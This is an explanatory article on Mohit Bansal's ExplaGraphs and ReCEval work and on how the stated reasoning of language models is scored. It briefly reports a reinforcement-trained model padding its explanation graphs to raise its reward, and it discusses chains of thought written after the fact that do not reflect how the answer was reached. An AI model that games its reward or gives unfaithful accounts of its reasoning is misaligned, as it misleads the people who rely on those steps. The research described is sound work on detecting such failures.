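# Mohit Bansal's work on checking stated reasoning: ExplaGraphs and ReCEval

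## Why check the reasoning as well as the answer

Mohit Bansal is a computer scientist at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill. Much of his work concerns language models, the programs behind chatbots. These models learn from large amounts of text to predict what text comes next, and they can write out the steps that lead to an answer. A sequence of such steps is a reasoning chain, and researchers call it a chain of thought when a model writes it. Bansal is the last-named author of two papers on whether this kind of reasoning is sound.

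In *ExplaGraphs* (2021), by Swarnadeep Saha, Prateek Yadav, Lisa Bauer and Bansal, a model reads a belief and an argument and decides the argument's stance (whether it supports or counters the belief). The model then explains why by drawing an explanation graph, a set of short concepts joined by labelled arrows. *ReCEval* (2023), by Archiki Prasad, Saha, Xiang Zhou and Bansal, grades explanations by scoring each step of a reasoning chain on whether the step follows and whether it adds anything useful.

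Both papers appeared at EMNLP, a large annual conference on natural language processing. Bansal's staff page, *Mohit Bansal*, lists all five co-authors as current or former doctoral students. He is the last author on both papers, a position that usually goes to the senior researcher in this field, but the claims belong to all the authors.

### Why a right answer is weak evidence

Saha and colleagues start by objecting that most commonsense reasoning tests of their day had a model pick from a list of answers. A model can pick well without being, in the phrase *ExplaGraphs* borrows, "right for the right reasons." With two options, random guessing gets about half the answers right, and a model can do better by finding a statistical shortcut. People who write thousands of test questions fall into habits of wording. If the word "never" appears mostly in arguments against a belief, a model can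 learn to answer "counter" whenever it sees the word, without understanding the argument.

*Measuring AI Reasoning*, a guide for researchers by Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), gives an example from the multiple-choice test CommonsenseQA. Sammy wants to go where the people are, and the options include a race track, the desert, a roadblock and "populated areas". A model can choose correctly just by associating "people" with "populated". Practice can make similar shortcuts possible on harder material. A model that has seen three school maths problems of some type may have to work out the fourth, they argue, while one that has seen 10,000 can complete the next as a familiar pattern, but a correct answer gets the same score either way.

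Estimates of how often right answers come with bad reasoning vary a lot, partly because researchers count different things. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) covers 10,734 reasoning chains from three small open models. Depending on the model, between 50% and 69% of the right answers came with reasoning that scored below 0.8 on the paper's own scale, though a different cutoff would change these figures. For olympiad-level mathematics, Lee and Hockenmaier's survey *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (2025) cites a figure of 51.8% for invalid chains with correct answers.

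Despite those numbers, the final answer does carry some information about the reasoning. In *Reasoning Jury* (2026), a panel of models looked for defects in chains that one model, nemotron-3-super, wrote for the problems of a 2026 mathematics competition. Chains that ended in a wrong answer had 4.86 defects on average, 2.31 of them fatal in the panel's judgment. Chains that ended in the right answer still had 0.99 on average, 0.17 of them fatal.

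Many of those defects may be harmless. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) includes a close reading of 24 chains that had the right answer but contained an error. In eight, the model made the error in a line of thought it was only exploring, or repaired it before concluding. Seven errors concerned side claims, and another seven were calculation slips that didn't affect the result. Only two chains lacked a valid argument for their answer. In one, part of the question was whether a quantity goes up or down when a player puts a mute on a violin's bridge, and the model got the direction right by luck.

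Finding an error in the reasoning is therefore different from finding that the model got lucky, and the large percentages above cover errors in general. These errors still matter to anyone who uses the steps themselves. Nwadike and colleagues point to debugging, teaching and agents that operate tools, where one wrong intermediate step can do damage even if the final answer is correct.

### Three ways to judge reasoning

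The easiest way to evaluate reasoning is to mark only the final answer. This requires an answer key, any two markers will agree, and it scales to any number of questions. But a lucky guess gets the same mark as a sound argument. Nwadike and colleagues place answer-only results at Level 0, the lowest level in their ranking of evidence about reasoning. A study that publishes the reasoning chain without testing it reaches Level 1, and Level 2 requires checking the steps.

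One way to check a model's explanation is to compare it with one that a person wrote, but writing these explanations is slow. For *ExplaGraphs*, Saha and colleagues had people write and check the graphs. A follow-up, *Explanation Graph Generation via Pre-trained Language Models* (2022), calls collecting such graphs "expensive and tedious" and instead uses automatic edits to make extra training graphs.

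Money is probably a smaller problem than the fact that a good explanation is seldom unique. For example, to explain why preventing injuries is a reason to make seat belts compulsory, one person might point to lives saved and another to hospital costs. A model that points to hospital costs will look wrong when compared with a reference that points to lives saved. Saha and colleagues acknowledge this for their task, where several graphs can be correct for the same belief and argument. People also disagree about which steps an explanation needs. Lee and Hockenmaier mention the step "A part of something is present in that something", which the annotators of one dataset marked as necessary and those of another did not.

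The alternative is a reference-free score, such as ReCEval, which can be applied without a human-written chain for comparison. It can therefore be used on questions that nobody has explained before, and a chain does not lose points for taking an unusual route. But the score's reliability depends on the judge. *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2024) introduced REVEAL, a dataset of model-written steps labeled for relevance, support from evidence and logical correctness. The automatic judges of that time performed poorly on it, especially in assessing logical correctness and detecting contradictions, which are most of what a judge is needed for. Models have improved a great deal since then, and *Reasoning Jury* pools several of them.

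People are still needed, because testing whether the judge is any good again requires human labels. Those labels are not always clear-cut. In a pilot for *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, raters disagreed most over exploratory reasoning, where a model tries an idea and may abandon it. Lee and Hockenmaier warn that existing scores would mark down a wrong step even when the model later corrects it.

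### Validity, informativeness and faithfulness

Whatever the method, a judge of reasoning has to decide what to look for. Suppose a model gets the following question. A ferry takes vehicles up to 2.0 metres high. Nadia's van is 1.9 metres high, and a roof box adds 0.3 metres. Can the van board with the box on? The model writes:

1. With the box on, the van is 1.9 + 0.3 = 2.2 metres high.
2. The limit is 2.0 metres, and 2.2 is more than 2.0.
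3. So the van cannot board.

**Validity** is about whether each step follows. If the model had written 2.3 in step 1, that step would be invalid, but the answer would still be right. Nwadike and colleagues call a chain valid when its steps are correct by the rules of the subject and consistent with one another and with the conclusion. They propose two measures of validity. The step validity rate is the average share of steps that pass a check, and the verified solution rate is the share of chains in which every step passes. With the error in step 1, the ferry chain gets two thirds on the first measure and zero on the second. Prasad and colleagues call their version of validity correctness, which requires a step's conclusion to follow from the step's premises and contradict nothing earlier.

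Lee and Hockenmaier distinguish validity from groundedness, which is agreement with the facts in the question. A model that misreads the van's height as 1.8 metres and adds 0.3 to get 2.1 has made a valid step from an ungrounded premise.

In ReCEval, **informativeness** is whether a step adds something that makes the model's answer easier to predict, even if that answer is wrong. The line "The ferry carries vehicles" is true and follows from the question, but it is uninformative because it doesn't help with the answer. If the model forgets the roof box and writes that the van is 1.9 metres high, under the limit, so it can board, the step about the height is very informative about the answer "yes", although that answer is wrong. Lee and Hockenmaier use a similar category, utility, for whether a step contributes to reaching the *correct* answer. They treat informativeness as closely related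 to utility, which is reasonable as long as the model's answer is right.

The difference between validity and utility also matters in practice. Lee and Hockenmaier review results for process reward models, which score each step of a chain and are often used in training. Models trained on data about which steps lead to correct answers were significantly worse at spotting invalid steps than those trained on validity labels, even with the same underlying language model. Selecting training examples for both validity and utility produced a strong scorer.

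**Faithfulness** is about whether the stated steps produced the answer. If a model has learned from its training text that questions with a height limit nearly always have the answer "no", it may settle on "no" at once and write the three steps afterward, as a post-hoc explanation. Every step is still valid and informative. Rereading the steps would not reveal the problem, because they would be word for word the same if the model had used them to reach the answer.

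Nwadike and colleagues reason that if a model depends on its steps, changing a step that matters should change the answer in a predictable way. In the ferry example, one could edit step 1 so that the box adds 0.05 metres and the van comes to 1.95, let the model continue from there, and see whether "no" becomes "yes". The researchers' intervention faithfulness rate is the average share of such edits that have the expected effect. A low rate can also result from sound reasoning, though, because the model could use the question's figure of 0.3 metres to correct the edit and still answer "no".

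A chain can also be faithful but invalid, so neither property guarantees the other. For example, a model might actually add 1.9 and 0.3, incorrectly get 2.3, and base its answer on that. A score based only on the text of the question, chain and answer can provide evidence about validity and informativeness, but it can't establish whether the chain is faithful.

According to Lee and Hockenmaier, most researchers use "faithfulness" to mean consistency with the question and the earlier steps, while others use it to mean an accurate picture of the model's internal process. *GRACE* (2026), a set of test chains with labels for each step, uses it to mean consistency with the supplied context. Of the GRACE chains with at least one unfaithful step, 49.5% still reached the right answer, sometimes because the model drew on remembered knowledge that happened to match and sometimes because it corrected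 itself. This figure doesn't measure whether the steps produced the answer, which is what Nwadike and colleagues mean by faithfulness.

They accept that chains of thought are often unfaithful in this sense, and argue that researchers should measure and improve faithfulness instead of giving up on chains as evidence. This seems right for someone who wants to know how well a model can argue, but it is less reassuring if the goal is to learn why the model acted as it did.

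### Entailment and NLI models

To check validity automatically, a program needs a way to tell whether one statement follows from others, a relation called entailment. For example, "The van is 2.2 metres high" entails "The van is more than 2 metres high". The reverse isn't true, since a van more than 2 metres high could be 3 metres high. Researchers who work with everyday language use a looser standard than logicians. They say one text entails another if a typical reader of the first would conclude that the second is most likely true.

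A natural language inference (NLI) model takes two texts and estimates whether the first entails the second, contradicts it, or is neutral towards it. For example, "The van is 2.2 metres high" is neutral towards "The van is blue". The model learns to do this from many labelled pairs of texts. To check a step in a reasoning chain, one gives the model the step's premises as the first text and its conclusion as the second.

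Lee and Hockenmaier suggest that ready-made NLI models may not be suited to judging validity, and they name ReCEval among the work that relies on them. In their comparison of results on REVEAL, a model of this type did well on groundedness but fell more than ten percentage points behind general language models with suitable instructions at judging validity. The objection is a serious one, though the comparison covers only commonsense questions, and Prasad and colleagues combine the NLI model with a second measure of correctness.

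Entailment is also stricter than the relation between argument and belief in ExplaGraphs. The argument "Night-shift workers have no way home" supports the belief that the town should run a later ferry, but is far from entailing it. An explanation graph has to fill that gap, usually with everyday knowledge that the argument leaves out.

Saha and colleagues offer evidence from explanations that people wrote and checked, and Prasad and colleagues offer evidence from errors deliberately inserted into reasoning chains. Errors that models made on their own, in ReCEval and later evaluations, are a harder test.

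## ExplaGraphs: explanation graphs written and checked by people

Take the belief "Factory farming should not be banned" and the argument "Factory farming feeds millions". The argument supports the belief, but it doesn't mention bans, and the belief doesn't mention food. *ExplaGraphs* uses this pair as one of its main examples, and its text gives four edges (labelled arrows) that bridge the gap:

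- (factory farming; causes; food)
- (millions; desires; food)
- (factory farming; has context; necessary)
- (necessary; not desires; banned)

Each edge joins two concepts by a relation and forms a rough sentence. Together, the edges mean that factory farming produces food, millions of people want food, so factory farming is necessary, and necessary things shouldn't be banned. "Food" and "necessary" appear in neither the belief nor the argument, so they come from everyday knowledge. The last edge is worded awkwardly because the writer has to choose from 28 relations, which the researchers adapted from ConceptNet, a database of everyday facts.

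Saha and colleagues have readers assume that every subjective claim in the graph is true and judge only which stance follows from it. So the edges don't have to be true. A campaigner against factory farming, for example, would deny that the practice is necessary.

### What makes a graph correct

ExplaGraphs uses graphs partly because a program can check their form, which it can't do with free text. This helps both in collecting good examples and in scoring models. Saha and colleagues also point out that a graph can show two facts meeting at one concept, as the first two edges do at "food", while a plain list of facts would have to repeat that concept. A graph can also bring in outside concepts, unlike an explanation that only highlights words in the question. However, a short paragraph could make the same case more gracefully, and the limit of three words per concept leaves little room for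 conditions or degrees.

The structural rules are the ones a program can check:

- The graph has between three and eight edges.
- It includes at least two concepts from the belief and two from the argument, in their original words.
- It is connected, meaning that no part is cut off from the rest.
- It has no cycles, so nobody can follow the arrows back to where they started. A graph that calls vegans the opposite of meat eaters gains nothing by adding that meat eaters are the opposite of vegans.

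The four factory-farming edges pass, with "factory farming" counting towards both the belief and the argument.

A person has to check the semantic rules. Every edge must make sense by itself, and the graph as a whole must be non-trivial, complete and unambiguous. A trivial graph restates the belief as one of its facts. For the opposite belief, that factory farming should be banned, the edge (factory farming; desires; banned) would make the graph trivial. A complete graph leaves no step for the reader to fill in, so the example needs the edge (necessary; not desires; banned) to connect necessity to the ban. An unambiguous graph leads to only one stance.

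### How people wrote and checked the graphs

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, first wrote beliefs and arguments on 71 debate topics. They did this in an ordinary first round, then in three harder rounds where they had to write pairs whose stance a model would predict incorrectly. If the model got the stance right, the worker had to rewrite the belief or the argument, with three or four tries in all. This makes shortcuts in the wording less useful for predicting the stance. All the development and test samples come from the harder rounds. The dataset has 3,166 samples: 2,368 for training, 398 for development and 400 for testing. No topic appears in more than one of the three sets.

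Another worker then received the belief, the argument and the correct stance, and drew a graph. The web page enforced the structural rules, so only the meaning needed checking. Three verifiers saw the belief and the graph, but not the argument, and decided whether the graph supported the belief, countered it or was incorrect. The graph passed if the majority's choice matched the correct stance.

Hiding the argument from the people checking the graph is the best idea in the design. Anyone who reads "Factory farming feeds millions" knows the stance at once and could approve a graph that adds nothing. Without the argument, checkers have to work out the stance from the graph.

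If a graph failed, a different worker with a good record repaired it by adding, removing or replacing edges, and the verifiers checked it again. The share of correct graphs was 67% at the first check, 81% after one round of repair and 90% after two. A third of the original graphs failed even though the people who wrote them had passed entry tests and already knew the answer, which is useful context for the scores of models.

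The check shows that a reader can infer the stance from the graph, but not how anyone arrived at the stance. The writers were given the stance with the task, so the human-written graphs are post-hoc explanations too.

The average graph has about five concepts and four edges. Most graphs (79%) include a concept from outside the belief and argument, and 59% branch instead of forming a single line. Saha and colleagues also found that negated relations, such as "not desires", are about as common in graphs that support a belief as in graphs that counter it, so a model can't find the stance by counting negations.

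### Three levels of evaluation

Level 1 checks the model's stance. Samples with the right stance go on to level 2, which checks the structural rules, and those that pass go on to level 3, which checks the meaning.

The main score at level 3 is semantic correctness accuracy (SeCA), which automates the verifiers' job. Saha and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, on graphs that people had checked and on correct graphs spoiled by random changes to their edges. Like the verifiers, the trained classifier is given the belief and the graph without the argument, and it labels the graph "support", "counter" or "incorrect". SeCA is the share of all samples that have the right stance, a valid structure and a label that matches the true stance. It is reference-free, like ReCEval's step scores. Two other scores compare the model's graph with human ones, one by how similar the edges are in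 meaning and the other by how many edits would turn one graph into the other.

Another test removes one edge at a time. A second RoBERTa model estimates the probability of the correct stance from the belief, the argument and the graph, both with and without that edge. If removing the edge lowers the probability, the edge counts as important. Removing (necessary; not desires; banned) from the example should lower the probability, since no other edge mentions the ban.

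Even human-written graphs score only 46.8% on this test. One likely reason is that this model, unlike the verifiers, is given the argument, which may be enough to determine the stance regardless of the graph. An edge can therefore be essential to the explanation without affecting the model's output.

### Right stances, wrong graphs

Saha and colleagues tried two kinds of system. In a stance-first system, RoBERTa predicts the stance from the belief and argument, and then a text-generating model such as T5 generates a graph to explain it. In a graph-first system, RoBERTa predicts the stance from the belief, the argument and a graph that has already been generated.

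They also built a more specialised graph-first system, called "structured" in the table below. It selects phrases from the belief and argument, generates extra concepts, estimates how likely each possible edge is, and searches for the most probable set of edges that forms a connected graph without cycles. The last row gives the results when human-written graphs replace the model's. All figures are percentages on the test set.

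| Graphs from | Right stance | Valid structure | SeCA | Accepted by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5, stance first | 87.2 | 38.7 | 19.0 | 10.5 |
| T5, graph first | 69.0 | 32.5 | 13.5 | 8.7 |
| Structured, graph first | 72.5 | 62.5 | 20.0 | 12.5 |
| People | 91.0 | 91.0 | 83.5 | 80.3 |

The gap is most striking in the first row, where the system gets 87.2% of stances right but people accept only 10.5% of its graphs. Anyone who looked only at the stances would think the system understood the arguments quite well.

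RoBERTa predicted the stance, and T5 then wrote the graph with no information about how RoBERTa had reached that prediction. The gap therefore shows that T5 was bad at writing explanations, not that a single model could predict the stance but not explain it. Even a perfect graph from this system would be a defence of another model's prediction.

The graph-first result is more informative. RoBERTa gets 87.2% of stances right with no graph, 69.0% with T5's graphs and 91.0% with human ones. The predicted stance therefore depends on the graph to some extent, and T5's graphs lower accuracy. This is as close as ExplaGraphs comes to testing faithfulness (whether the stated reasoning reflects what produced the answer). The gain from human graphs also needs careful interpretation, because people wrote them knowing the stance and under rules that required the graph to reveal it, so in a sense the input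 contains the answer.

The structured system searches for a well-formed graph, which raises its share of valid structures to 62.5%, far above T5's, but people accept hardly any more of its graphs than of T5's. Many of the rejected graphs contain edges that are incoherent or contradict common sense. On the development set, the system's SeCA was 23.9 for samples where the human-written graph was a single line and 11.6 where it branched.

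### How far to trust SeCA

People checked every model-written graph with a valid structure, using the same procedure as before. Their verdicts matched those of SeCA's judge 68% of the time, which makes the judge a poor way to decide whether a particular graph is correct.

SeCA also seems to overrate the kind of graph that models produce. It gives the structured system 20.0, where people give 12.5, and its scores for the five systems in the paper (the other two use BART, a model similar to T5) are between one and a half and two times the scores people give. For human-written graphs the gap is only about three points. SeCA ranks all five systems in the same order as people do, so it is more useful for comparing systems than for estimating how good any of them is.

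According to UNC Chapel Hill's project site for ExplaGraphs, a system can exploit SeCA through shortcuts, and human evaluation is necessary. The site's rules also forbid repairs that would raise the structural score without improving the explanation, such as adding a random edge to join two disconnected parts of a graph.

### Training on wrong graphs

Saha, Yadav and Bansal returned to the task in 2022 with *Explanation Graph Generation via Pre-trained Language Models*. A larger version of T5, trained in the same way and still predicting the stance first, raised SeCA from 19.0 to 34.7. Its mistakes were often structural, with 20% of its graphs disconnected, 6% containing cycles, and 14% using too few concepts from the belief or the argument.

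They then trained the model with wrong graphs as well as right ones. About 7,500 of the wrong graphs broke a structural rule, about 2,400 had relations swapped at random, and 1,336 were human drafts that had failed verification. In the version with the highest SeCA, training penalised the model when it did not score the right graph clearly above the wrong one. This brought SeCA to 43.5, and extra training on a database of everyday facts brought it to 45.0. More of the total gain since 2021 came from the larger model than from the new training method.

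The human drafts were the most useful incorrect graphs. On the development set, the two artificial kinds together raised SeCA from 31.6 to 35.1, and adding the drafts raised it to 38.4. This makes sense because people's mistakes are usually subtler than random swaps.

The evaluation may be partly circular, because SeCA's judge also learned from graphs that people had checked during data collection. A model trained on the rejected graphs may partly be learning which graphs the judge accepts. Saha, Yadav and Bansal therefore asked people to compare graphs from the old and new training methods on 150 samples where both had the right stance and a valid structure. People preferred the new graph in 43% of cases and the old one in 30%, so at least some of the improvement is real. But this comparison doesn't measure the share of graphs that people would accept. If SeCA still overestimated that share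 as much as it did in 2021, the true figure would be well below SeCA's 43.5%.

### Later language models

The leaderboard on the project site stops in July 2022, and its best model score is 43.5. Later work mostly uses the development set because the test answers are not public. For example, in *Explanation Graph Generation via Generative Pre-training over Synthetic Graphs*, Cui, Li and colleagues (2023) first trained BART on artificial pairs of questions and graphs and gained 11.3 points of SeCA over ordinary BART.

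*Reward Engineering for Generating Semi-structured Explanation* (Han, Buntine and Shareghi, 2023) tested GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. Given six worked examples and a list of the permitted relations, GPT-4 got 95.0% of stances right but scored only 13.8 on SeCA. The gap looks even larger than T5's, and this time one model produced both the stance and the graph.

However, most of the failures were structural. Only 27.9% of GPT-4's graphs satisfied the structural rules, and about half of those passed SeCA. When GPT-4 had two examples and no list of relations, it scored 2.0 on SeCA. A model that understands an argument can still fail by using a label outside the list or leaving one concept unconnected.

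An earlier experiment also suggests that format accounts for much of the difficulty. *Language Models of Code are Few-Shot Commonsense Learners* (2022) had a model trained on computer code write the graphs as Python programs, with the stance already supplied. With 30 examples, the code model scored better on every measure than a T5 model trained on 1,500. An ordinary text model with 30 examples reached a SeCA of only 10.8.

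Han and colleagues had more success with FLAN-T5-XXL, an open model with 11 billion parameters. After ordinary training, its SeCA score was 35.2. They then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, and raised the score to 48.5, with 92.0% of stances right. The reward depended partly on similarity to the human graph. When they let the model change more from its starting point, it began to pad its graphs because this increased the reward. One graph contained a cycle in which cosmetic surgery was a synonym of plastic surgery and plastic surgery was a synonym of cosmetic surgery.

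Two assessors also ranked three graphs for each of 100 samples, without knowing which was the human one. The human graph's average rank was 1.94, almost level with 1.98 for the reinforcement-trained model's. The assessors put the human graph last in 75 of 200 rankings, more often than either of the model's. These rankings are only weak evidence that the model had nearly caught up with people on samples where it had the stance right, because the two assessors barely agreed with each other (a kappa of 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The original verifiers answered a narrower question, which stance the graph implies, and their answers could be compared with a known one.

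These results are at least three years old, and GPT-4 is several generations behind current models. They are a poor guide to how well a 2026 model would write the graphs, especially since so many of GPT-4's failures concerned format.

### When the graph is part of the question

ExplaGraphs is still in use, but often for a different task. *G-Retriever* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2024) included it in GraphQA, a benchmark that tests whether models can answer questions about graphs. The model receives the human-written graph as part of its input, answers "support" or "counter", and is scored only on the share of correct answers. *LLM as Graph Kernel* (2026) and *Towards a Learnable Retriever for Textual Graph Question Answering* (2026) use the dataset in the same way.

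This tests whether a model can read an explanation, while the original task tests whether it can write one. It is also much easier, because people wrote these graphs so that a reader could recover the stance from them. The equivalent 2021 result is RoBERTa's 91.0% with human graphs, which Saha and colleagues treated as an upper bound. The best system in He and colleagues' tests gets 87.1%, which isn't comparable to a SeCA of 43.5.

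The samples differ too. The test answers are hidden, so He and colleagues pooled the 2,766 training and development samples and divided them again. Workers wrote over a third of these samples in the first round, before they had to fool a model. He and colleagues don't mention keeping the topics apart in the new split.

High accuracy on this version doesn't even show how a system uses the graph. G-Retriever supplies the graph twice, once as text and once as a "graph token", a list of numbers that a separate neural network computes from the graph. Di Francesco, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *On the Token Collapse Phenomenon in Textual Graph Soft Prompting*, found that the tokens were nearly identical for every graph. They trained a version that used the same token for every graph, and it got 85.56% of stances right, the same as the original. Deleting the text of the graph lowered accuracy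 to 66.43%, not far above the 58.8% from always giving the more common answer. However, the system had always had the text during training, so some of that drop may come from the unfamiliar input rather than the loss of the explanation.

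## ReCEval: its scores and the test on planted errors

Prasad and colleagues open their paper with a school science question: what keeps the Moon orbiting Earth? The question comes with some facts, including that moons orbit planets and that gravity causes orbits. A language model answered "Earth's gravity", which is right, but its reasoning was poor. Slightly shortened, with brackets around each claim, it went:

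1. [The Moon is a moon] and [Earth is a planet], so [both are planets].
2. [Gravity causes orbits], so [gravity makes the Moon orbit Earth].

Each bracket holds a reasoning content unit (RCU), a single claim that is either a premise or the conclusion of its step. Step 1 has two premises, and step 2 has one.

Step 1 is incorrect because its premises give no reason to call the Moon a planet. It is also uninformative, since that label doesn't help explain what keeps the Moon in orbit. Step 2 leads straight to the answer, but Prasad and colleagues count it as incorrect too, because it skips the claim that the Moon orbits Earth. Since a reader can work out that claim from the facts supplied, Lee and Hockenmaier would call a step like this valid but incoherent, meaning that it relies on something the chain hasn't yet established.

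ReCEval finds the RCUs automatically. It uses a semantic role labelling model, which identifies who does what to whom, to break each sentence into claims. A few grammar rules then sort the claims into premises and conclusions. The last claim is normally the conclusion, but a claim straight after "because" or "since" is a premise.

### Four scores for each step

The **entailment score** is the probability, according to an NLI model, that a step's premises entail its conclusion:

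entailment score = P_entail(premises, conclusion)

A conclusion that is merely compatible with the premises gets a low score. The score is deliberately strict to catch unsupported claims. But people often leave out obvious premises, so Prasad and colleagues added a looser score based on pointwise V-information (PVI).

Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, introduced PVI to measure how hard an individual example is for a given kind of model. It is the difference that a text x makes to the log-probability of another text y:

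PVI(x → y) = log P(y | x) − log P(y)

A positive value means that x makes y easier for the model to predict, and a negative value means that x makes it harder. The value depends on the model. For example, encrypting a text removes none of its information, but a model that can't decrypt the text can't use that information.

The **PVI score** of a step is PVI(premises → conclusion). "Gravity causes orbits" probably makes "gravity makes the Moon orbit Earth" much easier to predict, so step 2 could get a high PVI score despite the missing link.

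The **consistency score** compares the conclusion with each earlier claim r, where r can be a sentence supplied with the question or the conclusion of an earlier step:

consistency score = 1 − max_r P_contradict(r, conclusion)

If the NLI model gives a 0.9 probability that the conclusion contradicts one earlier claim, the score is at most 0.1, however well the conclusion fits the others.

**Information gain** measures informativeness. It is the PVI of the step towards the answer, given the steps before it:

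information gain = log P(answer | earlier steps and this step) − log P(answer | earlier steps)

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the answer has a probability of 0.2 before a step and 0.6 after it. The step's gain is ln 0.6 − ln 0.2 = ln 3, or about 1.1. If the next step repeats the same point and leaves the probability at 0.6, its gain is ln 1 = 0. If it instead lowered the probability to 0.3, its gain would be about −0.7. Prasad and colleagues average the log-probability over the answer's tokens (words or parts of words), so that a long answer doesn't get a lower figure just for being long.

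The formula uses the model's own answer, so a chain can gain information at every step and still reach a false conclusion. Only the other three scores can detect this problem.

The PVI models also need human-written chains for training, although ReCEval doesn't need a reference chain to score a new one. Prasad and colleagues fine-tuned T5-large, a model with 770 million parameters, on human-written chains from the same dataset as the chains they wanted to score. Using ReCEval on a new kind of question may therefore require human-written chains to train on first.

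### Why the worst step decides

For each of the four scores, a chain gets the score of its worst step. In the illustration above, the chain with step gains of 1.1 and 0 therefore gets an information gain score of 0.

One bad step can ruin an argument, and averaging the step scores can hide it. If nine steps have an entailment score of 0.95 and one has 0.05, the average is still high, at 0.86, while the minimum is 0.05. Jacovi et al. (2024) make the same point in the title of their REVEAL paper, *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link*.

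The drawback is that one false alarm can also give a good chain a low score, and long chains have more chances for one. If the NLI model wrongly marked down 5% of good steps, independently of one another, a flawless ten-step chain would have about a 40% chance of a low score. The test on planted errors would hardly reveal this problem, because half of the explanations in its source dataset have only one or two steps.

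### ROSCOE and Somers' D

ReCEval's main rival in the tests is ROSCOE. Golovneva, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *ROSCOE*, proposed 18 scores in four groups:

- Alignment scores turn sentences into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and mostly measure how closely each step matches the most similar sentence in the question.
- Similarity scores compare whole chains with the question, or steps with one another to find repetition.
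- Logical inference scores use an NLI model to look for contradictions, much as ReCEval's consistency score does.
- Language scores cover grammar and fluency.

Researchers still compare new methods with both ROSCOE and ReCEval, as in *Markovian ODE-guided scoring can assess the quality of offline reasoning traces* (2026).

To test such scores, one can take sound human-written chains, use a program to spoil some of them, and check whether the spoiled chains score lower. Both groups of researchers measure this with Somers' D. Take every possible pair of one intact chain and one spoiled chain. Then

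D = (pairs where the intact chain scores higher − pairs where the spoiled chain scores higher) / all pairs

D is 1 for a perfect score and about 0 for a useless one. Without ties, a D of 0.4 means 70% of the pairs are in the right order, and a D of 0.9 means 95% are.

Somers' D depends only on the order of the scores, so a high value doesn't provide a cutoff for accepting or rejecting a chain. Golovneva and colleagues found that a cutoff suited to detecting repetition in one dataset would flag almost every chain in another, including the intact ones.

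### Moving the errors

The chains come from EntailmentBank, which Dalvi, Jansen and colleagues described in *Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees* (2021). They built it from 1,840 school science questions, 340 of them for testing. Trained annotators spent about 20 minutes on each question, combining known facts into intermediate conclusions and then combining those until they reached the answer. In a good explanation for the Moon question, the first conclusion is that the Moon orbits Earth, because moons orbit planets and Earth is a planet. Combining this with the fact that gravity causes orbits leads to the answer that gravity makes the Moon orbit Earth.

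Golovneva and colleagues had already planted errors in these chains, but some of the errors were in facts copied from the question. For example, their program could change "Earth is a planet" to "Earth is not a planet". An intact chain repeats the supplied facts almost word for word, so any score that compares the chain's wording with the question's will drop when one of those facts changes. Such a score can detect the error without assessing the reasoning.

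Prasad and colleagues therefore planted errors only in intermediate conclusions, such as "so the Moon does not orbit Earth", a claim that wasn't in the question. In this example, ROSCOE's similarity score is 0.86 for the intact chain, 0.24 with the original error and 0.67 with the new one. ReCEval's score for correctness within a step falls from 0.91 to 0.21 with the original error and 0.25 with the new one.

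The same thing happened across the test set. On negated claims, the D of ROSCOE's alignment scores fell from 0.92 with the original errors to 0.40 with the new ones, while ReCEval's fell from 0.94 to 0.88. This is good evidence that the alignment scores had relied on the shortcut. They may also have dropped because Golovneva and colleagues had fine-tuned their embedding model on errors planted in the old way. ROSCOE's logical inference scores fell much less on negated claims, from 0.91 to 0.82.

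The new test is harder in other ways too. Its "hallucinations" are now distractors that EntailmentBank supplies with each question, so they share more words with the question than sentences from unrelated problems would. In one chain about classifying galaxies by shape, the conclusion that shape can be used to classify objects is replaced by "classification is a kind of process", which is true but doesn't follow. Prasad and colleagues also added paraphrased repetitions and irrelevant true statements.

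### Results on the harder test

The table gives Somers' D on the test set. The last column shows the best result from any group of ROSCOE scores in the comparison, and a dash means the paper doesn't report that combination for this test.

| Planted error | Entailment | PVI | Consistency | Information gain | Best ROSCOE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.45 | – | 0.62 |
| Negated claim | 0.86 | 0.14 | 0.88 | – | 0.82 |
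| Swapped claims | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.22 | – | 0.22 |
| Verbatim repetition | – | – | – | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| Paraphrased repetition | – | – | – | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Irrelevant step | – | – | – | 0.67 | 0.54 |

ReCEval has the best result for five of the six errors, with its largest lead on hallucinations. Its lead on swapped claims is also fairly large, but its score of 0.39 is still weak, since it means only about 70% of pairs are in the right order. ROSCOE does better on verbatim repetition, which makes sense because identical sentences have very similar embeddings and are easy to spot by comparing steps directly.

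No single score works well on every type of error. The PVI score is excellent on hallucinations but nearly useless on negation, probably because adding "not" to a sentence leaves most of its other words as predictable as before. The consistency score has the opposite weakness, since a hallucinated claim can be irrelevant without contradicting anything. On the development questions, the consistency score's D for hallucinations was only 0.14, so the 0.45 in the table may overstate how well it detects them.

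The paper's headline figures use whichever variant did best on each type of error, so the 0.89 for hallucinations and the 0.88 for negation come from different scores. Someone checking a new chain wouldn't know in advance which score to trust. However, Prasad and colleagues also use ROSCOE's best score for each error, and ReCEval's advantage on correctness doesn't depend on this selection, because its entailment score alone beats the best ROSCOE result on all three correctness errors.

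Correctness and informativeness also need separate scores. On the original planted errors, ReCEval's correctness scores reached only 0.09 on repetition errors, and its information gain score reached only 0.04 on negation errors.

### What the scores depend on

Much of the remaining error comes from splitting the steps into RCUs. When Prasad and colleagues replaced the automatic RCUs with RCUs from the human-written trees, the entailment score's D on the development questions rose from 0.71 to 0.89 for hallucinations, from 0.84 to 0.94 for negation and from 0.37 to 0.54 for swapped claims. The trees record which premises each conclusion rests on, while the automatic method uses only the premises it finds in the same sentence.

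The scores also depend on how much earlier text they cover. For negation, the consistency score did best when it covered all earlier conclusions (0.90, against 0.79 with only the previous step). Information gain did better with two earlier steps than with all of them, so the researchers used two. With only two, a step could repeat something from much earlier in the chain and still appear to add information. The planted repetitions are a poor test of this, because each copy follows directly from the original in the tree.

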